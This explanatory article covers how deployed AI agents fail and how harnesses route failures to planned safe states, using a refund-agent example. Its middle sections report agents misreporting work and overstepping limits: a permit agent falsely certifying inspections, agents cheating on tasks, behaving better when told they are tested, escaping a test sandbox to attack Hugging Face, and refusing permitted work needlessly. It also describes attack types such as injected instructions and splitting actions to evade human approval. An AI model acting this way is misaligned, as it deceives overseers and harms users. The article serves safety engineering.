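# How AI Models Fail in Deployment and How Systems Turn Failures into Planned Safe Outcomes

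## What are undefined behaviour and named safe outcomes?

A deployed AI model is a trained model that people or other programs rely on for real work, such as answering customers, editing software or steering a vehicle. Every model sometimes produces wrong or useless results, and it also receives inputs that its developers never considered. The software around the model must then handle whatever the model returns. If engineers planned for this, the system ends up in a state they chose, such as a declined request or a stopped car. Otherwise, the outcome depends on how the code happens to be written, which programmers have long called undefined behaviour.

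A named safe outcome is one of a short list of end results that engineers choose, test and label in advance. They route failures to these outcomes instead of leaving the system's behaviour undefined. The phrase is not a standard term, and safety engineers more often speak of safe states and fallbacks, which overlap with it.

### A refund agent and its parts

For example, an online shop might let customers request refunds through a chat window. A language model reads their messages and has five tools, which look up an order, fetch the returns policy, list the refunds already paid on an order, send money through a payment provider, and send the customer a reply. A model that works in steps and acts through tools like these is called an agent.

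The model does not move money itself. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context to an output, and here both are text. When the output contains a request to pay £40 against a certain order, an ordinary program called the harness reads the request, calls the payment provider and puts the provider's answer into the model's next input. *Harness Engineering* (2026) counts everything in an agent except the model as harness. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, uses a stricter definition that requires a loop of reasoning, action and observation, an interface to tools, management of what enters the model's context, and at least one control that works even if the model does not follow its instructions. Code in the harness that checks the refund against the purchase price meets this last requirement, but a line in the prompt forbidding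 larger refunds does not.

The whole system also includes the order database, the payment provider, the shop's staff and the written returns policy. If a customer receives the same refund twice, that is a failure of the whole system, whichever part caused it.

Many things can go wrong. The model may misread an amount. A customer may paste in text that looks like an instruction from the shop's manager. The payment provider may send the money, then lose the connection before confirming, which leaves the harness with no evidence of whether the payment went through. Or a customer may return an item bought half with a gift card, which the policy does not mention.

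### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes three things that everyday speech calls errors. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. Faults can lie dormant until some input activates them, and many errors never cause a failure because the program overwrites the bad value or doesn't use it.

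The definitions apply at every level of a system, and a component's failure is a fault in the system that contains it. Suppose the model fails by reading "£15.00" as "£1500". For the harness, that wrong output is an external fault, and the pending payment of £1,500 in its memory is an error, which has not yet affected the shop. If the harness compares the amount with the order and discards the request, the system does not fail. Otherwise the payment goes out and the system has failed too. Planned fallbacks act after the model fails, to prevent the system from failing.

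A safe system therefore does not need a model that never fails. *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook, explains that engineers can build safe systems from unreliable components by adding safety mechanisms to the design. But reliability alone does not make a system safe. The chapter uses the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's example of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but when it does burst, the pressure may be much higher and the explosion worse. A better model could have a similar effect if the shop responds to its good record by letting it pay out larger sums unchecked.

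Avižienis and colleagues also divide failures by whether they come with a warning. A payment call that returns an error code is a loud failure, while a well-formed request for the wrong amount is a quiet one that the harness will carry out unless something checks the content.

They also judge failure by the system's purpose rather than its written specification, which helps explain undefined behaviour. A system can follow its specification and still fail its users, in which case the fault is in the specification. The fault may be a simple omission, such as the shop's missing rule on gift cards, which has no effect until the first customer with a gift card writes in.

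### Undefined behaviour in the C language

The C programming language has a formal category for omissions of this sort. Its standard defines undefined behaviour as behaviour that follows the use of an erroneous construct or erroneous data and "for which this document imposes no requirements". Svoboda's *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, a draft from the C committee's study group, gives the example of a program that stores a zero at position x of an array whose five elements are numbered 0 to 4, when x is 42. A language could report an error, end the program or enlarge the array, but each response requires a check on x at every access, which takes time. C's designers wanted speed, so the standard does not require the check and therefore cannot require any particular response.

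Undefined behaviour can also cause a program to lose its safety checks. A compiler, the program that translates C into machine instructions, may assume that undefined behaviour never happens. Programmers sometimes try to guard a counter against overflow (growing past the largest number its type can hold) by testing whether x + 1 is greater than x. Signed integer overflow is undefined, so the compiler may treat the test as always true, and many compilers remove it from the finished program. Svoboda adds that such bugs often stay hidden at the low optimisation settings programmers use during development, so many tests miss them.

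Unspecified and implementation-defined behaviour are much milder than undefined behaviour. Behaviour is unspecified when the standard allows two or more possibilities and the compiler may pick any of them, as with the order in which a function's arguments are evaluated. It is implementation-defined when the compiler's makers must also document their choice. *C Standard Terms for Behaviour* quotes the standard's example, which is what happens to the highest bit of a signed integer when a program shifts its bits to the right. Programmers can plan for either kind because the standard or the compiler's manual limits what may happen, whereas undefined behaviour has no such limits.

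Two features of undefined behaviour in C matter for AI systems. First, behaviour can be undefined without anyone declaring it so. Keaton (2018) points out in *Implicit Undefined Behavior in C* that the standard imposes no requirements on subjects it does not mention, which leaves behaviour there undefined. Second, an implementation can define what the standard does not. Svoboda notes that some compilers document what they do on an out-of-bounds write, so the behaviour is well defined on those platforms. A harness can likewise define what happens in cases that would otherwise be undefined for a model.

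### Why a learned model always answers

A function is total if it has a value for every input in its domain, and partial if some inputs have none. Division is partial, since 6 ÷ 0 has no value. A programmer can make it total by defining a result for division by zero, or by using the language's type system to keep zeros out. *Total Functional Programming* (2004) argues that partial functions compromise functional programming, a style modelled on mathematics, more than people commonly recognise, and proposes a discipline that rules out programs that never finish. To make a function total under this discipline, the programmer has to handle every case.

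A learned model is total without anyone having settled anything. Consider a classifier trained on pictures of cats and dogs. It rests on what *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the closed set assumption, that no classes exist other than those in the training data. Its last step is usually the softmax function, which turns the raw scores a (for cat) and b (for dog) into probabilities:

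P(cat) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

P(dog) has the same formula with e^b as the numerator, so the two probabilities add up to one whatever the scores are. If the classifier is given a picture of a toaster and outputs scores of 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", the probability of "cat" is about 0.95. Softmax has no "none of the above", as *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) puts it, and the confidence on an anomalous input can be arbitrarily high. To let the model decline, developers have to change the training objective by adding an explicit reject option or giving up the normalisation.

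At each step, a language model applies softmax to its whole vocabulary of word pieces, so it always produces another piece until it produces the one that marks the end. It can write "I don't know", which is useful, but the harness will treat that text like any other answer unless a programmer wrote code to recognise it. Servers also crash and connections drop, but these are failures of the infrastructure that runs the model, and they tend to be easy to notice.

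The computation is well defined, because the model's weights fix its output or the probabilities from which the software draws one. But nobody has specified what the classifier should return for a toaster, or what the rest of the system should do when it receives "cat". Undefined behaviour in an AI system is whatever the system does in a situation for which nobody has specified what it must do. In one respect, this is harder to handle than undefined behaviour in C. A C programmer can usually write down the boundary (x below 0 or above 4) and test for it, but nobody can list everything that is neither a cat nor a dog, because the set of unknown classes is unlimited.

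### What makes an outcome named and safe

The remedy is to make the whole system total on purpose, so that every output of the model, including the useless ones, leads to an end result that somebody chose. Such an end result counts as a named safe outcome if it passes five tests:

- Engineers chose it before the failure happened.
- The system can reach it from that particular failure. A plan to email a supervisor is no help when the network is down.
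- People and other programs can distinguish it from success.
- The system records that it occurred, and why.
- It is safe in the setting where the system operates.

Designers easily overlook that a safe outcome must be distinguishable from success. Müller and Slind, writing in *The Computer Journal* about how logicians handle undefined inputs, compare two methods to a shoe shop. In one, every result carries a tag showing whether you got the shoes you asked for. In the other, you hand the clerk a pair of shoes when you ask for one, and you get your own pair back if the shop lacks what you wanted. You receive shoes either way, so receiving them doesn't show whether the request succeeded. The refund agent could easily have the same flaw. Suppose the tool that lists earlier refunds returns "£0" whenever the database fails to answer. The model then concludes that nothing has been refunded yet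 and requests a second payment. Although engineers chose that default in advance, it isn't a named safe outcome, because the model can't distinguish it from a real total of £0.

The closest official counterpart is "Fail in Known State", a control in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from NIST, the US standards institute. The control is a template in which an organisation fills in the state to which the system must fail, the types of failure and components covered, and the information the system must preserve to make restarting easier. The template has no field for how anyone else would recognise that state.

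A safe state is a condition of the system, while a fallback is the action or component that takes over when the normal path fails. *Safe state* (2025), an entry in the EU-funded CCAM Taxonomy of automated driving terms, follows the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 in defining a safe state as an operating mode, after a failure, without an unreasonable level of risk. If a self-driving car loses its main computer, the backup controller that steers it to the roadside is the fallback, and being stopped there with the hazard lights on is the safe state. This safe state becomes a named safe outcome once the car also logs the event under a separate label and reports it to the operator as a failed trip.

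### Fail-safe, fail-secure and the fire door

Engineers have a family of terms for how a thing behaves once it has failed:

- Fail-safe: the failure leaves a condition that does little harm. When a hose breaks on a train with air brakes, the pressure drops and the brakes go on.
- Fail-secure: the failure leaves the protection in place. A laboratory door stays locked from the outside during a power cut. Software engineers say that a check fails closed if its breakdown blocks the action, and fails open if the action goes ahead.
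- Fail-fast: the program stops at the first sign of trouble and reports it, for example by exiting at start-up when its settings file is missing.
- Fail-silent: the component sends nothing at all in place of something wrong. A faulty sensor that drops off a network behaves this way, and the other units need a timer to notice.
- Fail-operational: the system carries on, usually because it has spare parts. Some airliners can complete an automatic landing after one of several redundant channels has failed.

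The word "safe" means different things in different fields. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, meaning that the harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service. For electronic door locks, "fail-safe" and "fail-secure" describe only the lock's state without power, which doesn't determine whether people are safe. According to the US National Institutes of Health bulletin *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a fail-safe lock is unlocked without power and a fail-secure lock is locked.

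A fail-secure lock does not normally trap people in a burning office. iDigHardware's *FAQs about fail safe and fail secure* (2022) explains that most electric locks control entry only, and the inside handle works with or without power. US workplace rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) forbid any device on an exit door that could hinder escape if the device fails. An ordinary office door can therefore be fail-secure, keeping burglars out during a power cut while still letting everyone leave.

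The door between an office floor and the stairs is harder to design. People who have fled into the stairwell may meet smoke there and need to get back onto a floor from the door's locked side, so the lock has to be fail-safe. But the door is usually also a fire door, which must stay latched to hold back flames. An electric strike, the powered part in the frame that holds the latch, must therefore be fail-secure on a fire door, because a fail-safe strike would release the latch when the power failed. Builders meet both demands with a fail-safe lock on the handle. Without power, the handle turns freely, but the door stays latched until someone turns it.

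The refund agent faces a similar conflict. If its fraud check stops working, blocking every refund protects the shop from thieves, but it also withholds money from a customer who was charged twice and needs it for rent.

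## How do deployed models fail?

The shop has to know which failures to expect before it can decide what should happen after one. A failure mode is a distinct way in which a component or system stops doing what its users require. The table below sorts failure modes by what the harness can detect when it has to respond, which is only whether a reply arrived, whether it parses, and what it requests. Many lists sort them by cause, such as a vague prompt or a gap in the training data, but the cause is rarely visible at that moment.

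| Failure mode | What the harness sees | Example from the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| No reply, or a late one | Nothing before the deadline | The model's server is overloaded and the customer waits |
| Malformed or cut-off reply | Text that does not parse | A payment request breaks off before the order number |
| False reply | Well-formed text | The agent tells a customer that the shop never refunds gift cards |
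| Wrong or unauthorised action | A valid tool call | The agent refunds the wrong order |
| Needless refusal | A polite message | The agent turns down a refund that the policy allows |
| Endless run | One ordinary step after another | The agent looks up the same order forty times |
| Slow change | Normal replies, whose quality shifts over weeks | After a model update, the agent accepts more late returns |
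| Steering by an attacker | Valid output that serves someone else | A pasted "note from the manager" triggers a payment |

The rows overlap. An attack usually reaches the harness as a false reply or a wrong action, and slow change shows only across many conversations. Attacks and slow change have their own rows because detecting them requires different evidence, such as where a piece of text came from or how this week's refusals compare with last month's.

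### Missing and malformed replies

A missing reply is a loud failure only if the harness has a deadline. Without one, the harness cannot tell a slow model from a dead one. This is harder when agents wait for each other. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 2,500 runs in which agents acting for different people or organisations had to cooperate or bargain. The lead agents routinely submitted their final work before the others had answered, and did so more often in larger teams. The paper adds that current systems of this kind cannot distinguish a request still in progress from a deadlock, in which each side is waiting for the other.

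Malformed tool calls are easier to catch than calls that fail during execution. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on more than 300 tools, separates the two. A malformed call names a tool that does not exist or gives arguments in the wrong format, and a harness can reject it before anything happens. A call that fails during execution has the right form but asks for something impossible, such as sending a message to a user who does not exist. By the time it fails, the request has reached another system, and the harness may have to check whether anything changed there.

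Replies also break off when the model reaches its limit on output length. The harness usually can't parse the fragment, but if "refund 40" is cut to "refund 4", a harness that accepts plain text could treat it as a valid request to refund £4. A format that requires a closing bracket prevents this, because the harness can discard any request that lacks one.

### Replies that look normal

In one run that Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded, an agent working on an antitrust case listed an expert's report as "not reviewed because not provided". Another agent in its directory had the report, but the first agent had never asked for it. Only a comparison of the finished memo with the logs showed that the statement was false. Models also give false replies when they guess at answers they do not know.

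A false statement does more damage once the agent acts on it. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong et al., 2026) describes an agent that handled building permits in a simulated office. It could inspect records and prepare recommendations, but it was not allowed to finalise a permit with open requirements. A simulated user pressed it to avoid delays because the occupancy deadline was near. The agent checked the records and found that the building still had to pass a second fire-safety inspection. The user then told it not to begin a full re-review and, in the next message, to update the permit at once. The agent said that all inspections had passed and moved the permit to final closeout. Better record-keeping would not have helped, because the agent already had the correct information.

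An AI judge rated an average of 47.1% of runs unsafe across 12 agents and 1,072 scenarios. A second model played a pushy user in every run, and none of the agents used one of today's strongest models, so this figure isn't an estimate for ordinary traffic. An explicit warning about the limits of the agent's authority lowered the rate for most types of risk.

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects public posts in which users describe agents misbehaving in ordinary use. Of 3,607 incidents, an AI classifier labelled 622 as destructive actions and 237 as unauthorised access. It rated 121 incidents severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and 1,468 negligible. Nobody has verified the posts, and nobody knows how many runs had no incident, so the posts establish that such failures occur but not how often.

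Needless refusals attract less attention because they look like caution. In the study by Shekkizhar and colleagues, an agent whose built-in browser was switched off reported that it had no access to the web, although it could fetch pages by running a script. The other agents accepted this report and stopped trying. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 often gave up politely after an error instead of looking for a workaround. An operator that counts every refusal as a safe result would record both failures as successes.

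Each step in an endless run looks reasonable. Shekkizhar and colleagues saw agents repeatedly send the same question to others that had already answered "unavailable". In some teams, this spread until every agent was asking and none ever submitted the work. The harness can detect an endless run only by counting steps, time or money. Costs rise quickly because an agent typically sends its whole history back to the model at each step. In the tests by Li and colleagues, instructions of about 30,000 tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes) were sent with every model call, so a task with 12 calls used about 360,000 tokens on instructions alone.

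### Degraded service at Anthropic

A model can also get worse while its name stays the same. This happened to Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the problem to three bugs in the software and servers that run the models.

The first bug appeared on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made this far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request had gone to a wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too. Some users therefore had a run of bad replies while others saw nothing unusual.

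The second bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai characters appeared in the middle of English answers and obvious syntax errors appeared in code. The third, a compiler fault, sometimes made the software drop the most probable next token. Engineers had added a workaround for a similar symptom in December 2024. They removed it in August, believing they had fixed the root cause, but this exposed a deeper bug.

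Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the complaints were inconsistent because each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic's status-page record, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the incident as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug. A business using Claude during those weeks could have caught the Thai characters with a simple check, but its only sign that requests had gone to the wrong server would have been a gradual rise in poor answers.

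Changes around a model can have a similar effect. When Shekkizhar and colleagues added specialist agents to a team, the existing agents often stopped sending work to the right agent, although they had done so reliably before.

### Microsoft's taxonomy of attacks and accidents

In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI products to find their weaknesses, published a taxonomy of failure modes in agents. The team first listed the failures it had found in Microsoft's agents. Researchers, security staff and product groups across the company then vetted and refined the list, and interviews with outside developers helped refine it further.

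The taxonomy separates security failures from safety failures. A security failure compromises the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, while a safety failure harms users or society, for example by giving some customers worse service than others. The taxonomy also classifies each failure mode as novel or existing. Novel modes occur only in agents, such as failures in the messages between agents. Existing modes, such as bias, also occur in other AI systems but become more likely or more harmful in agents.

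The team revised the list in June 2026, after 12 months of attacks on deployed agents. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* presents seven new modes:

- Agentic supply chain compromise: a plugin, tool description or prompt template from a third party contains plain-language instructions that change what the agent does, without any malicious code.
- Goal hijacking: instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent towards a different goal, although the attacker has not taken over the agent as a whole.
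- Inter-agent trust escalation: a compromised agent claims a false identity or more permissions than it has, and the agent coordinating the work does not check.
- Visual attacks on computer-use agents: an agent that works by looking at a screen obeys instructions that people would not notice there, such as text too small to read.
- Session context contamination: material that an attacker introduces early in a session biases later steps, without any single step setting off a safety control.
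- MCP and plugin abuse: an attacker exploits the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the usual standard for connecting models to tools, for instance with a malicious server that overrides the behaviour of a trusted one.
- Capability and architecture disclosure: the agent reveals its tool names, the structure of its instructions or the rules for when it asks a person, and an attacker uses these details to plan the next step.

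Real incidents prompted some of the additions. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents, came out in January 2026 and spread quickly. Its plugin marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins, including some that posed as trading bots and stole users' login details.

However, the failure mode that the red team exploited most consistently, bypassing human approval, was on the list from the start. Attackers can wear reviewers down with requests, or split a large action into steps that each look too small to review. If the refund agent needs a person's approval for refunds above £50, an attacker could ask for six refunds of £45. Microsoft describes the frequency of these bypasses only as "very high", so a shop cannot turn the finding into a probability.

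### Failures without an attacker

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied failures that occur without an attacker. They collected traces (full records of runs) from seven popular frameworks in which several agents work together on tasks such as coding and mathematics. With expert annotators, they analysed 150 traces and identified 14 failure modes. The annotators agreed well on which modes a trace contained, with a kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They then used a language model, which they had checked against human labels, to annotate more than 1,600 traces.

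The 14 modes fall into three groups. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses the taxonomy to diagnose its own agents, reports each group's share of all failures. System design issues, such as ignoring the task's instructions, account for 44.2%. Misalignment between agents, such as drifting off the task or failing to ask when something is unclear, accounts for 32.3%. Verification failures, in which agents stop too early, skip checking their work, or check it and wrongly approve it, account for the remaining 23.5%.

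The seven failure modes that Microsoft added and the 14 from Cemri and colleagues have very little in common, mainly because the teams used different methods. Microsoft attacked agents and found failures such as poisoned plugins, while Cemri and colleagues read records of ordinary work and found failures such as agents stopping halfway. A team that deploys agents needs both lists, but it has to translate them into the signals its harness receives. For example, an agent that stops too early sends the harness a normal final reply, so a rule that waits for an error message will never catch it.

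The percentages also come from older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, and today's agents probably fail in different proportions. But the verification problem persists. Shekkizhar and colleagues used much newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim.

### How often agents cheat

An agent may also reach the goal in a way its user would reject. Researchers call this reward hacking, or cheating. The harness detects a finished task and, in some cases, a wrong action along the way. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

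*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the order among the models that cheated least is uncertain, but they cannot explain the gap of 62 percentage points between the lowest and highest rates.

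The scores depend heavily on the choice of scenarios. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie in Gray Swan's test, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports different results from an unfinished benchmark by another group, Goodhart Labs. On that benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. The 4.1% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often Opus 5.5 would cheat on a shop's refunds.

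Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In a scenario designed to tempt the agent to cheat, peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single scenario, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds up more widely, low cheating rates in tests will overstate how well the newest models behave in deployment.

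*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, so the problem is not confined to a few badly designed tests. Cheating has also harmed outsiders. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

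### Scoring failures of the refund agent

The shop cannot work on every failure mode at once. Failure mode and effects analysis, which the US military developed in the 1940s and carmakers later adopted, is the classic method for deciding where to start. For each mode, a team writes down the cause and the effect, then assigns three scores from 1 to 10:

- Severity is how bad the effect is.
- Occurrence is how often the failure happens.
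- Detection is how likely the failure is to slip past the existing checks, so 10 means that they would almost never catch it.

The product of the three is the risk priority number, and the team starts with the highest. Here are three failures of the refund agent with made-up but plausible scores:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent refuses a valid refund, and the customer gives up | 4 | 7 | 8 | 224 |
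| An attacker's text makes the agent pay out many false refunds | 9 | 2 | 7 | 126 |
| The provider's confirmation gets lost, and the agent pays twice | 5 | 4 | 3 | 60 |

Double payments get a low detection score, meaning they are easy to catch, because the shop compares its records with the payment provider's every evening, while needless refusals score high because a customer who gives up leaves no trace in the accounts. The exercise is useful even if the team never multiplies the scores, since it makes them ask how they would find out about each failure.

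Multiplying the scores is questionable because they are ordinal, which means that they rank things without measuring how far apart they are. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but multiplication treats it as twice as bad, which nobody has shown. Suppose the team keeps all its judgements but relabels the severity levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The new labels keep the levels in the same order, so they are as legitimate as the old ones. Severities of 4, 5 and 9 become 8, 16 and 256. The needless refusal now scores 448, the double payment 192 and the attack 3,584. Relabelling alone has moved the attack from second place to first.

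Very different risks can also receive the same number. A disaster with scores of 10, 2 and 3 and a nuisance with scores of 2, 5 and 6 both multiply to 60. The 1,000 possible combinations of scores yield only 120 different products.

Carmakers have largely responded by no longer multiplying the scores. In 2019, the American and German industry associations AIAG and VDA published a joint handbook that replaces the product with a lookup table. The team looks up its combination of scores to get a high, medium or low priority for action. Severity carries the most weight, so frequent nuisances cannot easily outrank a rare disaster. The table still depends on its writers' judgement, but that judgement is visible, and the team does no arithmetic on ordinal scores.

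Another option is to replace the scores with real quantities and calculate an expected loss. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 100 refunds of £40 in every 10,000 requests, and the shop fails to notice 80% of them. The expected loss is 100 × 0.8 × £40 = £3,200. If the agent also pays 20 refunds of £40 twice, and the evening check misses 10% of these double payments, they add an expected loss of 20 × 0.1 × £40 = £80. If an attack costs £50,000, happens once in 100,000 requests and gets past the checks 70% of the time, its expected loss per 10,000 requests is 0.1 × 0.7 × £50,000 = £3,500.

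The team can meaningfully add and compare these sums, unlike the products, but they are only as good as the estimates behind them. Nobody really knows how often the attack will happen, and if the true rate is once in 30,000 requests, its expected loss more than triples. The team also has to decide whose losses count. Customers bear the £3,200 loss from needless refusals, so an analysis of the shop's own costs might leave it out.

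Both the scores and the sums treat each failure separately, but real failures often combine. Microsoft's testers frequently used one injected instruction to plant another in the agent's memory, where it could take effect in later sessions. Anthropic's three bugs were hard to diagnose because they overlapped.

### Why no list of modes can be shown complete

The analysis also covers only the failure modes that someone thought to list. Microsoft's list grew by seven modes in little more than a year, and the company says its testers found some failures it had not anticipated. Cemri and colleagues studied agents that worked as one team, but Shekkizhar and colleagues needed a list of 20 modes for agents that belonged to different owners, who might mislead each other or leak secrets. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a group of agents whose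 push for consensus anchored their forecast on a midpoint, a failure that "does not map cleanly to a single" entry in Cemri and colleagues' list. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) predicts that use in more fields will reveal new types of failure.

Researchers often stop looking for failure modes when new records no longer add any, as Shekkizhar and colleagues did. This is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that the list is complete. Suppose the shop closes its list and then sees no new mode in 2,500 further conversations. If each conversation has a probability p of showing a new mode, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^2500, which stays above 5% as long as p is below about 0.12%. The shop therefore can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, a new mode in roughly one conversation out of 830. With 10,000 conversations a week, that would mean about 12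 unlisted failures. The calculation also assumes that future conversations resemble past ones, which a new model version or a determined attacker can change overnight.

Even with better data, the shop could not list every failure. A failure is a departure from correct service, so the shop would have to know what correct service is in every situation, including those its policy omits, such as the return of an item bought half with a gift card. It can cover every reply with broad categories based on whether the reply arrives before the deadline and whether it parses. But all replies that arrive on time, parse and are still wrong fall into one category, and nobody can list all the ways a reply can be wrong, so the shop can complete its list only by adding an entry for "anything else".

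## Why is an unplanned response to failure dangerous?

A failure that is missing from the shop's list still produces some response. The harness runs whatever code comes next, and the agent takes whatever step seems most likely to finish the task. Suppose the tool that lists earlier refunds returns a record that breaks off partway, so that the entry for a £40 refund stops just before the word "paid". The trouble then builds in four steps:

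1. The bad output flows onward. The harness has no rule for incomplete records, so it passes the text to the model.
2. The next component guesses what the text means. The model concludes that someone started the refund and never completed it.
3. The agent improvises towards finishing the task. It sends the customer £40.
4. Nobody has tested the result, and nobody owns it. No developer ever ran the system on half a record, and no employee has the job of looking for customers with two refunds. The evening comparison with the payment provider finds nothing wrong, because both sets of records show two payments.

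Each step is reasonable given the one before it. A planned response could stop the sequence at any point, but this is easiest at the start, where a rule rejecting incomplete records would have sent the case to a staff member.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents a case in a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs. One nightly job looked for themes across the user's notes. A malformed character cut off one of its requests, and the server replied with an HTTP 400 error. A script then saved the error text where the next model was supposed to get findings from the notes. That model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened, and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. The most important repair was a single symbol in the script that sent error messages to a separate channel.

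Wu analysed 22 incidents, all from one eight-week period, in which a system failed while every automated indicator stayed green. The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. People discovered about 70% of them by reading the output and noticing something odd, although the system had 4,286 automated tests. Wu left out failures that the tests caught, so this figure doesn't show that tests are useless. The figure also comes from a single system, which Wu runs.

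### How small failure rates add up

Long tasks give an agent many chances to meet a failure that nobody planned for. If each step has a probability p of an unhandled failure, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one in n steps is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 100, the chance of at least one unhandled failure is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Over 20 steps it is about 18%. To keep the risk over 100 steps below 5%, the shop would have to reduce the rate to about one unhandled failure in 2,000 steps. The chance of damage is lower because many unhandled failures do no harm.

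Independence means that a failure at one step does not change the chance of failure at any other. In practice, failures cluster. Suppose the payment provider works perfectly on nine days out of ten and fails 10% of the time on the tenth. The average failure rate is still 1%, but only about 10% of 100-step runs contain a failure, and those runs average ten failures each. The formula therefore overstates how many runs go wrong.

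Backups are less reliable than they look when failures cluster on bad days. If failures were independent, a call and its retry would both fail once in 10,000 attempts. When failures cluster on one day in ten, both fail once in 1,000 attempts. The shop's staff also get all of a bad day's failed cases at once.

One failure can also cause the next. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) describes a 2011 outage at Amazon Web Services that began when a configuration change sent heavy traffic to a network too small to carry it. Machines started to fail, and those that needed space elsewhere kept searching for it without pausing long enough between attempts. Their searches added traffic, and the outage took down Reddit, Quora and about 70 other sites.

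Copied code also links failures. In the system that Wu studied, an automated tool inserted the same bug into eight scripts. A guard that failed open caught the resulting error, and all eight scripts silently skipped a new validation check.

### Failures that agents do not notice

An agent is more likely to pass on bad output if it doesn't notice it. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) deliberately broke agents' tools to measure how often the agents noticed. The agents worked on 24 tasks in simulated environments, such as a file system, a trading account and a travel-booking service. Some trials had no fault. In others, a timeout, missing tool or renamed parameter produced an explicit error. In the quiet condition, the call succeeded but returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing.

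Six models completed 1,920 trials. They came from the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families, each with one version that reasons at length before acting and one that does not. A separate model, which was not told whether a fault had occurred, read the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

| What the tool returned | Share of trials in which the agent treated it as a problem |
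|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 26.8% |

Agents reported problems in about a quarter of trials when nothing was wrong (last row), so the wrong value itself accounts for only about 32 of the 58.8 percentage points in the row above. Detection rates for the three kinds of explicit error were within a point of each other, although each kind needs a different repair, so agents seem to respond mainly to the presence of an error message.

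Kraishan told the two Claude models to check briefly whether each result was what they expected, but this did not improve their detection of wrong values, which was 60.6% without the instruction and 59.6% with it. The test used one prompt on one family of models, so other instructions might still work.

The faults affected the tasks less than one would expect from the detection rates. Two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, because the models' choices vary. After a corrupted value, the figure was 60.4%. Only a missing tool clearly lowered it, to 39.9%. But this measure covers only what the agent changed in its environment. An agent that reads a wrong account balance and repeats it to the user misinforms the user without changing the environment.

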